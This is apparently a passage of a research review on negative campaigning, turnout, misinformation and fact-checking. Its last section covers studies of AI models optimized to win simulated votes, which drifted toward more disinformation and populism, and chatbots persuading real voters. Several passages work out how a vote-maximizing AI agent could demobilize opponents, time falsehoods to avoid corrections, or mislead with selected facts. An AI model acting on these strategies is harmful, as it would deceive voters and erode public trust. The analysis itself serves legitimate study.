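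Ansolabehere and Iyengar suggested that attacks might discourage the target's supporters, who would find it easier to stay home than to switch sides. But attacks might also put people off both candidates, or weaken their sense that voting is a duty. The first effect would help the attacking campaign, but it would have no obvious reason to want the other two, since it could lose just as many votes from them.

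### A dispute over ballots and memories

Wattenberg and Brians (1996) challenged this evidence in *Negative Campaign Advertising*. They found errors in the Senate data, such as missing votes for minor candidates. In Ohio, 9.4 percent of presidential voters had skipped the Senate race according to the data, but only 2.8 percent had according to the official returns. In the official figures, voters skipped negative and positive races about equally often.

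Turnout was still higher in the positive races, but the states differed in other ways. The positive group included North Dakota, which has no voter registration, and the negative group included several Southern states, where turnout was low. After Wattenberg and Brians controlled for registration rules and whether a state was in the South, the relationship between tone and turnout was no longer statistically significant.

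Wattenberg and Brians also used a national survey from 1992. Among people who recalled a specific negative ad from the presidential campaign, 84 percent said they had voted. So did 82 percent of those who complained that there were too many negative ads, compared with 76 percent of those who did not complain. In the journal version of their paper (1999), they disputed whether the experimental result held in real campaigns.

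Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon (1999), in *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data*, replied that remembering an ad is a poor measure of having seen it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to vote and probably also more likely to remember ads, so ads could appear to raise turnout even if they lowered it. They corrected for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses differences in exposure that don't depend on a person's interest in politics. With this correction, they found that negative ads reduced turnout in the same survey, and a new analysis of the Senate races had the same result.

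The objection to the memory evidence is convincing, but it doesn't make the 5-point estimate reliable. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and the Senate comparison used 34 races in very different states.

In the same 1999 debate, Kim Kahn and Patrick Kenney offered a compromise, arguing that reasonable criticism brings independents and people with little interest in politics to the polls, while unjustified mudslinging keeps them away. But Jackson and Sides (2005) reanalyzed the 1990 Senate elections in *Revisiting the Influence of Campaign Tone on Turnout in Senate Elections* and found no statistical support for these differences between groups. The tone of television ads had no significant effect on turnout either, although negative news coverage seemed to increase it.

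### What an average near zero can hide

In 2007, Lau and colleagues combined 57 findings on turnout. The average effect size (*d*) was −0.02 in the 21 findings on whether people intended to vote and +0.03 in the 36 on whether they actually voted. The overall average was about 0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. If negative campaigning changes turnout at all, it may raise it slightly.

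For an agent that tests its ads in surveys, an obvious way to estimate turnout is to ask people whether they plan to vote. But intentions differ from votes, so this measure could make attacks seem to lower turnout when they don't.

Attacks can still help a candidate win even if their average effect on turnout is zero. In a race tied at 500 votes each, suppose Moss's attack keeps 10 of Hale's supporters at home and motivates 10 of Moss's supporters who would otherwise not have voted. Turnout is still 1,000, but Moss now wins by 510 to 490. A study of total turnout would show no effect, even though an agent rewarded for the margin would be rewarded for a gain of 20 votes.

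The same attack could also backfire without changing total turnout. If Hale's supporters came out to defend their candidate while some of Moss's stayed home in disgust, Moss would lose. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a survey experiment in the 2025 Virginia governor's race to test whether attacks on the other party's candidate make partisans more likely to vote but independents less likely. Lau and colleagues found weak signs of this pattern, but only nine studies had tested it.

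An attack that keeps an opponent's supporter at home changes the margin by one vote, half as much as converting that supporter would. Wattenberg and Brians imagined an election in which 53 million people plan to vote for the Democrat and 47 million for the Republican. The Republican could win by keeping just over 6 million Democrats at home or by converting just over 3 million. Wattenberg and Brians thought converting 3 million would be easier, because most people who vote do so out of habit.

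### Attacks before and after people choose

Krupnikov (2011), in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?*, argued that earlier studies disagreed because they ignored when people saw the attacks. On this account, an attack lowers turnout only if it reaches people after they have chosen a candidate and is about the candidate they chose. An undecided voter can use the criticism to choose. But a voter who has settled on Hale and then learns something bad about Hale may not want to vote for Hale or start over and consider Moss, and so may stay home.

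A follow-up, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, found both effects in the same data. Attacks made people more likely to vote at one point in the campaign and less likely at others. If this is right, an agent could attack Hale early to win over undecided voters, then attack again late to discourage Hale's committed supporters. It wouldn't need to keep the late attacks from Moss's supporters unless the attacks caused a backlash, because criticism of Hale gives Moss's supporters no reason to doubt their own choice.

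### Positive ads at home, attacks elsewhere

Gordon and colleagues separated the effect of ads on whether people vote from their effect on whom people vote for. This is difficult because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, and positive and negative ads tend to run in the same places. Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for influences on the amount of advertising that wouldn't otherwise affect the vote. Their data covered 1,607 counties, according to The Democratic Strategist's *How Effective Are Political Video Ads?*

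They found that positive ads raised turnout, while negative ads did more to change the candidates' relative shares. Although negative ads also reduced turnout slightly, the results suggest that attacks help mostly by changing the balance of votes, and that positive ads are better at getting people to the polls.

This would give an agent a reason to vary its tone by place. Suppose a positive ad brings out 20 more voters in a county, and they split the same way as the county's other voters. An attack instead moves three voters from Hale to Moss.

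| County's split, Moss to Hale | Gain in Moss's margin from the positive ad | Gain in Moss's margin from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | +8 | +6 |
| 50–50 | 0 | +6 |
| 30–70 | −8 | +6 |

The agent would run the positive ad where Moss is strong and the attack everywhere else. Gordon and colleagues' simulations suggest that such choices could decide a close election. Kellogg Insight reports that a different advertising strategy could have changed the result in 2000, but that election was so close that almost anything could have changed it.

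### An experiment on two million voters

The best evidence on differential turnout comes from the 2020 presidential election. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, ran the campaign for eight months in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, mostly on social media.

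Acronym randomly chose some voters to see none of its ads. Aggarwal and colleagues compared 287,735 of them with 1,711,547 people Acronym had targeted, all aged 55 or under. Facebook could identify about 60 percent of the people targeted, who received an average of 754 ad impressions each. The researchers looked up everyone in official voting records, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories or intentions.

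Each voter had a Trump support score, a statistical model's prediction of how likely the person was to support Trump. Acronym targeted people with scores between 30 and 70.

| Group | Effect on turnout, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Biden leaners (scores of 30–40) | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Trump leaners (scores of 60–70) | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Overall turnout hardly changed. The difference between the two groups of leaners was 0.7 points and just reached statistical significance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 1.4. Taken alone, the fall among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence of a gap between the two sides than of demobilization.

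Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72 percent of them. They switched to the Trump support score after seeing data on early voting but before seeing final turnout. The score is a reasonable substitute, but switching partway through makes a borderline result less convincing. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the results from the same data and found larger effects with a machine-learning method. Their work makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't provide the new evidence that a second experiment would.

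The study also doesn't isolate the effect of attack ads. Acronym's ads were mostly anti-Trump early on and later a mix of anti-Trump and pro-Biden. No group saw only one kind, so positive ads may have caused much of the rise among Biden leaners.

The strongest effects were in early voting, where the gap between Biden and Trump leaners was 1.0 point in Biden's favor. For in-person voting, the gap was 0.3 points in Trump's favor, so some Biden leaners may simply have voted earlier than they otherwise would have. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the early ads may have worked better because they reached people who hadn't made up their minds. That would fit poorly with Krupnikov's theory, in which people are demobilized after they have chosen a candidate.

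### What 0.7 points is worth

In a state with a million registered voters, including 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners like those in the experiment, the ads would bring out 400 more Biden leaners and keep 300 Trump leaners at home. If all of them supported the candidate they leaned toward, Biden's margin would grow by 700 votes, or about 0.1 percentage points if 600,000 people voted. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 1,400 votes.

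But leaners don't all vote as expected. If a score of 35 means a 35 percent chance of supporting Trump, the 400 extra Biden leaners would split 260 to 140, adding 120 to Biden's margin. The 300 missing Trump leaners would have given Trump a net 90 votes. Biden's total gain would be only 210 votes. It could be larger if the ads mainly brought out actual Biden supporters and discouraged actual Trump supporters.

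Acronym spent about $2.70 for each person it targeted, so reaching these 200,000 people would cost about $540,000. That is about $770 for each vote added to the margin in the optimistic case and over $2,500 in the other. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that television costs $200 per vote. The ads were an expensive way to change turnout, though they may also have converted people, which the experiment couldn't measure.

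### Could an agent learn to do it?

An agent could easily aim discouraging messages at the other side's supporters, because campaigns already have scores like Acronym's. It could also measure the messages' effect on turnout unusually well, because US voting records show whether a person voted, though not for whom. The agent could withhold a message from a random group and later compare that group's actual turnout with that of the people who were sent it.

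An agent would struggle to detect an effect this small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.3-point fall in turnout, it would need about 430,000 people in each of two groups. Testing 50 different messages this way, with one shared comparison group, would take about 22 million people. Most of the results would also arrive after the election. An agent could therefore learn much faster which ads change people's preferences, and any drop in turnout would probably be a side effect of ads it had chosen because they changed preferences.

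Messages that tell people outright not to vote might have larger effects. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used an app that recorded the ads people saw on Facebook before the 2016 presidential election. They looked for ads that called for a boycott, gave false information about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked the candidate of the viewer's own side. All came from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the authorities. Turnout was 65.9 percent among people who saw such ads and 67.8 percent among similar people who didn't. The estimated drop was 17 points among nonwhite voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states.

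The 17-point effect is much larger than Acronym's results, and people were not randomly assigned to see the ads. The advertisers chose whom to target, and they may have chosen people who were already unlikely to vote. Kim and colleagues adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, and found no similar gap in a check using turnout from 2012. But the average difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen none. The study therefore isn't a good reason to believe the 17-point figure, but it is a good reason to test such messages carefully using past campaigns' records.

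### The cost to trust

Attacks may damage attitudes toward politics more consistently than they reduce turnout. Lau and colleagues found that negative campaigning lowered political efficacy, the feeling that one can influence government, by 0.04 standard deviations across 21 findings, and trust in government by 0.07 across 11. If that second average is right, the typical person exposed to negative campaigning trusts government less than about 53 percent of unexposed people do. Both effects are small but statistically significant, and they grew with the number of negative ads people saw. News coverage of the attacks may explain part of these effects.

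A vote-maximizing agent would ignore this loss of trust unless it also changed the margin. If an attack gained Moss 10 votes and made 10,000 people slightly more cynical about government, Moss's agent would count only the 10 votes. Hale's agent would do the same, and the same voters would see attacks from both sides. A campaign could measure trust in its pretests and penalize ads that lowered it, but it would give up votes for a benefit that went mostly to other people.

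## Whether misleading claims win votes after they are corrected

Most of the studies of negative campaigning discussed so far didn't record whether the attacks were true, so they can't show whether lying wins votes. That depends on whether voters believe a false claim, whether believing it changes their vote, and how much of that change remains after a correction. A campaign may also lose some of its own support if voters catch it misleading them.

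In the invented race, Moss's misleading ad about veterans' care gained 9 votes, or 4 if a newspaper corrected it, while the true ad about the bridge gained 6. Those numbers assumed that everyone who saw the ad also saw the correction. If only a fraction *q* of them see it, then

expected gain = *G* − *q*(*U* + *L*)

Here *G* is the gain without a correction, *U* is the part of that gain the correction undoes, and *L* is the votes Moss loses for having misled people. If *U* is 3 and *L* is 2, the misleading ad gains 9 − 5*q* votes. It beats the bridge ad unless more than 60 percent of its audience sees the correction.

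Many American campaigns face much less scrutiny than that. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, from the Duke Reporters' Lab, found 25 states in which no statewide or local news outlet consistently checked political claims. One was Ohio, where voters in a close House race repeatedly heard serious allegations about abortion policy that no local fact-checker examined.

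### Corrections usually change beliefs

People are fairly good at recognizing false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true stories as much more accurate than false ones, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.12. But the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had already refuted, and a careful campaign could probably write more believable ones.

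False claims still mislead some people. Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight survey experiments with 17,681 participants in the last two months of the 2020 US election (*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, 2022). They tested 21 widely spread claims, including one that Amy Coney Barrett, now a Supreme Court justice, had made homophobic remarks. For each claim, some participants saw nothing, some saw only the claim, and some saw the claim followed by a correction from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization.

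The claims alone raised false beliefs by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the fact-check lowered those beliefs by 10.5 points, so people who saw both believed the claims less than people who saw neither. About two-thirds of this reduction remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks.

A meta-analysis, *Fact-Checking* (2020), also found that fact-checks made political beliefs more accurate, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations across 30 results covering 20,963 people. If that average is right, the typical person who saw a fact-check had more accurate beliefs than about 61 percent of those who didn't. The effect was weaker for campaign statements and for corrections that refuted only part of a claim.

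### Accurate beliefs, unchanged votes

Spreading these beliefs would help a vote-maximizing agent only if they changed votes. In the 2020 experiments, neither the false claims nor the fact-checks changed feelings toward the people the claims were about by more than half a point on a 100-point scale. Someone could come to believe that Barrett had made homophobic remarks and still feel much the same about her. But participants saw each claim only once, and a campaign could repeat its most effective claim for weeks.

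Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, measured how correcting a claim affects the candidate who made it. In September 2016 they gave about 4,200 people an article about either birdwatching or Donald Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising. Some versions of the speech article added official figures showing a long-term fall in violent crime, and some of those also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures.

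In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who read the uncorrected article rated how much crime had risen at 4.17 on a five-point scale, on average. The average was 3.31 among those who also read the fact-check, and 3.62 among those who read both the fact-check and the chairman's denial, so disputing a correction may preserve part of a false belief. But Trump's supporters didn't rate him significantly lower after reading any version, even though many now knew he had misled them about crime.

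The second experiment was on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half the participants read a correction saying both states had gained jobs. Supporters of both candidates updated their beliefs. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read the correction were less likely to think he had won the debate, but their intention to vote for him was only 1 point lower on a 100-point scale. The standard error was 3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 5. This rules out a collapse in Trump's support, but not a loss large enough to decide a close race.

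In France, misleading claims about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right presidential candidate, gained her support even when a correction came with them. *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 2,480 people in five regions where the far right was strong, carried out during the 2017 presidential campaign. One group read false or misleading statements by Le Pen about immigration, a second read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the official figures, and a fourth read nothing. The table shows how the first three groups differed from the fourth, in percentage points.

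| What people read | Intention to vote for Le Pen | Same, among people who had overestimated migrant unemployment | Belief that refugees come for economic reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Pen's claims | +5 | +8 | +13 |
| Le Pen's claims and official figures | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Official figures only | No significant change | +5 | No significant change |

Most participants who saw the official figures learned them and believed them over Le Pen's, so distrust of the figures doesn't explain this. Guriev and colleagues think that the messages helped her partly by leading voters to give immigration more weight when choosing a candidate. A correction full of immigration statistics also reminds people of immigration, which would explain why even the true figures helped her among people who had initially overestimated migrant unemployment.

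But the experiment doesn't show that Le Pen gained anything by being inaccurate. Her statements also made an argument, and no group saw her make the same argument with accurate figures. If an accurate version had gained 5 points too, an agent working for her would have had no reason to choose the false one. The survey measured intentions immediately after people read the messages, and effects measured that soon usually shrink before an election.

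### False news and real votes

Evidence on actual votes is harder to get. In *Does fake news affect voting behaviour?*, Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe (2023) studied Trentino-Alto Adige/South Tyrol, an Italian region where some voters speak Italian and others German. False stories about Italy's 2018 election circulated only in Italian, so the German speakers served as a comparison group. Cantarella and colleagues counted each municipality's likes for Facebook pages that spread false news, then compared support for populist parties in 2013 and 2018.

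In a simple comparison of municipalities, each extra like was associated with 0.85 more populist votes, but most of that reflected other differences between the places. Cantarella and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.145 votes per like after accounting for these differences and using language to predict exposure. The effect was statistically significant but explained little of the populist parties' growth.

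Each like stands for an unknown number of people who saw the stories, so the estimate doesn't mean that a campaign could gain a vote by buying seven likes. The estimate also depends on the assumption that nothing but false news made populism grow faster among Italian speakers than among German speakers. In an earlier draft, from 2019, Cantarella and colleagues found a negligible effect that was not statistically significant. The evidence fits a small effect better than either no effect or a large one.

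Timing may matter more than these averages suggest. One of the most widely shared stories of the Italian campaign, an unfounded report that the governing party was planning voter fraud in Sicily, appeared the day before the election and drew more than 140,000 interactions. Few readers could have seen a correction before they voted, so a falsehood this late has a *q* close to zero in the formula. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies, found that professional fact-checkers are often slow, although people generally trust their corrections more than the faster ones that ordinary users write.

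### What getting caught costs

Lying could plausibly hurt a candidate, because people value honesty in politicians and might eventually lose patience after reading repeated corrections. Several experiments have tested this by varying how many of a politician's statements were false.

Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, showed Americans real statements by politicians and then fact-checked the statements. Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn't change supporters' opinions* reports that half of the 1,500 participants saw statements by Donald Trump and half saw statements by Senator Bernie Sanders. When participants saw equal numbers of true and false statements, they stopped believing the false ones but felt no worse about the politician. When most of the statements were false, they felt worse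 about the politician, but only by an extremely small amount.

Fact-checks hurt politicians more in an Australian experiment than in the American one. Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018), in *Does truth matter to voters?*, asked 370 people about the leaders of the two main parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten. After fact-checks of four false statements and one true one, average feelings toward the leader fell from 48 to 39 out of 100, while the comparable fall in the American experiment was from 45 to 43. The Australian falsehoods were fairly mild. In one, Shorten had greatly exaggerated how many people spend more than 90 minutes a day commuting.

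British voters also became less willing to vote for politicians from the party they supported after reading fact-checks of those politicians' statements, in two experiments reported in *Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023). This happened even when half the statements were true, perhaps because people expect politicians to be right more than half the time.

These results are the best evidence that lying hurts a politician's standing with voters, but they probably exaggerate the effect. In the Australian and British experiments, everyone saw fact-checks, and the researchers compared answers that people gave minutes apart. Participants could easily guess the purpose of the questions. Few real voters read four corrections of the same politician in a row, and the experiments didn't measure whether participants' disappointment lasted.

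A candidate may also be able to limit the harm by mixing true statements with false ones. In the Australian and American experiments, the same number of false statements did no measurable harm when an equal number of true ones accompanied them. An agent that learned this could mix its falsehoods with accurate claims, such as Moss's free clinic and Hale's votes against the bridge. The British results suggest that this wouldn't work everywhere.

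The American results allow a rough comparison of how much a lie hurts the candidate who tells it and how much it hurts the target. If four corrected falsehoods lower feelings toward the candidate who told them by 2 points, that is about half a point each. In the 2020 experiments, a false claim lowered feelings toward its target by less than half a point even without a correction. A candidate who openly lied about an opponent and was corrected might therefore lose at least as much as the opponent did. The two figures come from different studies, so they may not apply to the same race.

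However, a candidate faces this penalty only if voters know who is responsible. Many of the false claims in the 2020 experiments came from Facebook posts or fake news articles, with no candidate identified as the source. Outside groups can already spare candidates some of the backlash from harsh attacks, so they might also spare them the penalty for lying. An agent working for such a group would then have more reason to lie than one working for the candidate.

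The damage from a correction also depends on whether disappointed supporters abstain or switch to the opponent, because an abstention reduces the politician's lead by one vote and a switch reduces it by two. Aird and colleagues suggest that fact-checks may threaten politicians more in countries with compulsory voting, since voters elsewhere can abstain. In a polarized country, many people would rather vote for a liar from their own party than abstain or switch.

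Fact-checks can also help honest candidates. In *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate*, Wintersieck found that people rated a candidate's debate performance higher, and were more likely to vote for the candidate, when fact-checkers confirmed that the candidate's statements were accurate. Nyhan and colleagues point out that her participants were students, who may consider such information more carefully than most voters do. But if the result holds more widely, an agent should count a favorable fact-check as a benefit of telling the truth.

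### True facts, false impressions

A campaign can avoid much of this risk by misleading people with true statements. Moss's veterans ad is based on a real budget vote, so a fact-checker might rate it half true. In Wintersieck's research, half-true ratings had no effect on support for the candidate. The fact-checking meta-analysis suggests such ratings also do less to correct beliefs, since they refute only part of the claim.

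Fact-checkers do sometimes challenge what a statement implies. Trump's convention speech called violent crime an epidemic without directly saying it had risen, yet journalists responded with figures on its long decline. But an impression is harder to correct than a number. Hale would have to explain that the budget also raised spending on veterans, and many voters would hear only that Hale and Moss disagreed about it.

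The clearest evidence that misleading messages not flagged as false can do more damage than lies comes from research on COVID-19 vaccines, not elections. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested how 130 headlines affected people's willingness to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. According to a CIDRAP news report, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines, many of them accurate stories from mainstream outlets, lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

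The difference came from reach. A flagged post was more persuasive than an unflagged one when someone saw it, but all the flagged posts together received only 8.7 million views. More than 50 million people saw a single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine. The headline was factual, but it could easily mislead readers about the risk.

These are predictions from survey answers, and the researchers didn't measure how many people went unvaccinated. The result may also apply only partly to campaign ads. A campaign that pays for its audience can give a lie the same reach as a true statement, unless a platform or television station refuses to run it. Messages that spread through sharing and news coverage are a closer parallel. A newspaper that would never print an invented crime might put a real but very unusual one on its front page, and an agent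 could look for such stories and promote them.

### Deepfakes and labels

A label saying that a video is AI-made is also a correction, but a limited one. Viewers of Mike Collins's deepfake of Jon Ossoff can learn from a label that Ossoff never said he had only seen a farm on Instagram, but the label gives them no reason to doubt the implication that he knows nothing about farming. If voters reacted as the French participants did to Le Pen's corrected claims, the video could hurt Ossoff even among people who knew it was fake.

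Labels also pose more risk to the sponsor than newspaper corrections do. Everyone who watches a labeled ad has a chance to see the label, so *q* is close to 1, and the ad names the campaign that made it, so viewers who resent the trick know whom to blame. It is hard to predict from experiments with written claims whether the ad would hurt Ossoff more than Collins, because watching someone appear to speak may leave a stronger impression than reading a quotation.

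An experiment could randomly assign people to watch one of four videos: an unrelated video, the deepfake of Ossoff without a label, the same deepfake with a label, or an ordinary ad in which a narrator says that Ossoff knows nothing about farming. Everyone would then say whether Ossoff had really made the remark, rate both candidates and choose between them. Researchers should compare everyone who saw the labeled deepfake with everyone who saw the unrelated video. Including only the viewers who recognized the fake would bias the result, because they may follow politics more closely and have firmer opinions of Ossoff.

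The narrator's ad matters as much as the deepfake in this design. If the two ads hurt Ossoff equally, the fake footage would add only a risk of backlash, and an agent that measured votes would drop it.

Where ads must carry AI labels, the wording of the label could affect what an agent learns. If Moss's true ad about the bridge used an AI-made picture of it, the ad might carry the same label as a deepfake of Hale. If voters punished both ads equally, the agent would learn to avoid visible signs of AI, but not to avoid deception. A label such as "The person shown never spoke these words" would target the deception more precisely.

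### Which misleading messages an agent would choose

An agent seeking votes would probably mislead with selected facts more often than with made-up claims, because selected facts are less likely to be corrected and hurt the candidate less if they are. They would be most useful on an issue that already favors the agent's candidate, because even a rebuttal would keep voters thinking about that issue. The agent would have more reason to lie outright in the last days of a race, in places without fact-checkers, or when working for a group that voters don't connect with the candidate.

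All of this assumes that a misleading version of a message wins more votes than an honest one, which none of these experiments tested directly. Researchers could test this by comparing 50 true ads with misleading versions of the same topic, tone and length. If the misleading versions gained only slightly more votes on average, even a small chance of getting caught could make honesty the better strategy.

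The agent's own pretests might still lead it to choose misleading ads. A pretest that showed people Moss's veterans ad and then asked how they would vote would record the ad's full gain, because no newspaper or opponent would have answered it yet. The agent would choose that ad over the bridge ad even in a race where a correction was certain to reach everyone. Moss's campaign could avoid this mistake by also showing some participants Hale's likely reply.

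## What AI systems do when they are optimized to persuade voters

The evidence so far concerns which messages voters would reward, but an AI system might learn to write different ones. El and Zou studied this directly by training two language models to win votes from simulated audiences. Other researchers have had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of real people, then checked whether the chatbots' claims were true.

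### Training a model on simulated votes

El and Zou used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two openly available models with about 8 billion parameters each. Both are much weaker than the best models of 2026. El and Zou gave each model biographies of real congressional candidates and instructed it to write a one-paragraph campaign speech for each candidate that was as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. They used 1,024 biographies for training and another 1,024 for testing.

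For each training biography, the model wrote two speeches. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each wrote down their thoughts about the two speeches and then chose one. The voters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. One was rejection fine-tuning, which discards the losing speech and makes the model more likely to produce the speech that most voters preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. This resembles the agent described earlier that copies its best drafts.

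The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each voter thought. A vote shows only which speech won, while a voter's comment might show that the line about small businesses helped and the ending didn't. Training by text feedback tries to minimize

loss = −log *P*(winning speech | biography) − *λ* Σ log *P*(voter's thoughts | biography, both speeches)

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a piece of text and the sum runs over the 20 voters. If *λ* is 0, this is rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou set it to 1.

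They then ran each trained model against its untrained version on the new biographies and had GPT-4o check the speeches for disinformation and populist language.

| Model | Vote share against the untrained version | Speeches with disinformation | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% |
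| Llama, untrained | – | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% |

The paper's abstract makes these results sound more dramatic by combining figures from two models and reporting relative increases. It pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama under text feedback, while both increases come from Qwen under rejection fine-tuning, where its vote share rose only 2.4 points. In absolute terms, Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024, and its populism rate rose by 3.32 points, or about 34 more speeches.

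With 1,024 speeches from each version, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1 point in the disinformation rate, so none of these increases is convincing by itself. But the rate rose by similar amounts in all four trained models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### What the simulation measured

"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o flagged a speech for containing a number that wasn't in the biography. This would include both invented statistics and correct figures that the model writing the speech remembered from its training data. A false claim that Moss had personally saved the county hospital would pass the check because it contains no number.

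The increase in disinformation also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won by larger margins with these voters, but their disinformation rate didn't rise on average. Their use of populist language rose by an average of 19 percent, compared with 10 percent in the first experiment.

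El and Zou ran similar contests for sales pitches and social media posts, where dishonesty and success didn't always go together. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but the pitches did hardly any better. Llama's social media posts became more popular under text feedback while their disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Both results are hard to explain if falsehoods were what won these contests.

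The simulated voters may also have rewarded things that real ones wouldn't. El and Zou tested this with real people only for sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. That is encouraging, but a shopper reading about a phone case has no political loyalties and hasn't heard opposing arguments. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might penalize fabrications.

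The main limit of El and Zou's study as evidence about attacks is that both speeches in each contest promoted the same candidate, so there was no named opponent to criticize. El and Zou also didn't measure how negative the speeches were. One of their examples does suggest a shift toward attacks. Before training, a speech called its candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the candidate was running to oppose "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". In a real race against a Democrat, many voters would hear that as an attack on the opponent. The increase in populism can't be used to measure an increase in attacks, because the populism measure also counts phrases such as "fight for the people", which attack nobody in particular.

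### Chatbots and real voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on people before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots moved supporters of the other candidate by about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point preference scale, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The same article reports shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The largest American shift was roughly four times the effect of an average political ad, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*.

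Fewer people changed how they said they would vote. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift in preference remained a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding its purpose.

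The American experiment also tested whether a chatbot can talk people out of voting. Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to give the other candidate's supporters reasons to abstain, such as that one vote wouldn't change the result. The stated chance of voting rose by about 2.5 points among the chatbots' own side and didn't fall among the other candidate's supporters. The 95 percent confidence intervals rule out an average fall of more than 0.8 points, but not one as small as the 0.3-point drop among Trump leaners in Acronym's advertising experiment. On this evidence, an agent would do better to use its conversations to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote.

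Chatbots are also more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues. The AI models moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, but canvassers usually talk to people face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. In a separate experiment, the AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the same cause.

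### Persuading with facts

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can produce. In the 2026 experiments, they averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write short replies at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

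*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers experiments on 76,977 British adults, reached a similar conclusion by varying the chatbots' instructions. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the chatbot to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the idea that an agent would win mainly by knowing a lot about each voter.

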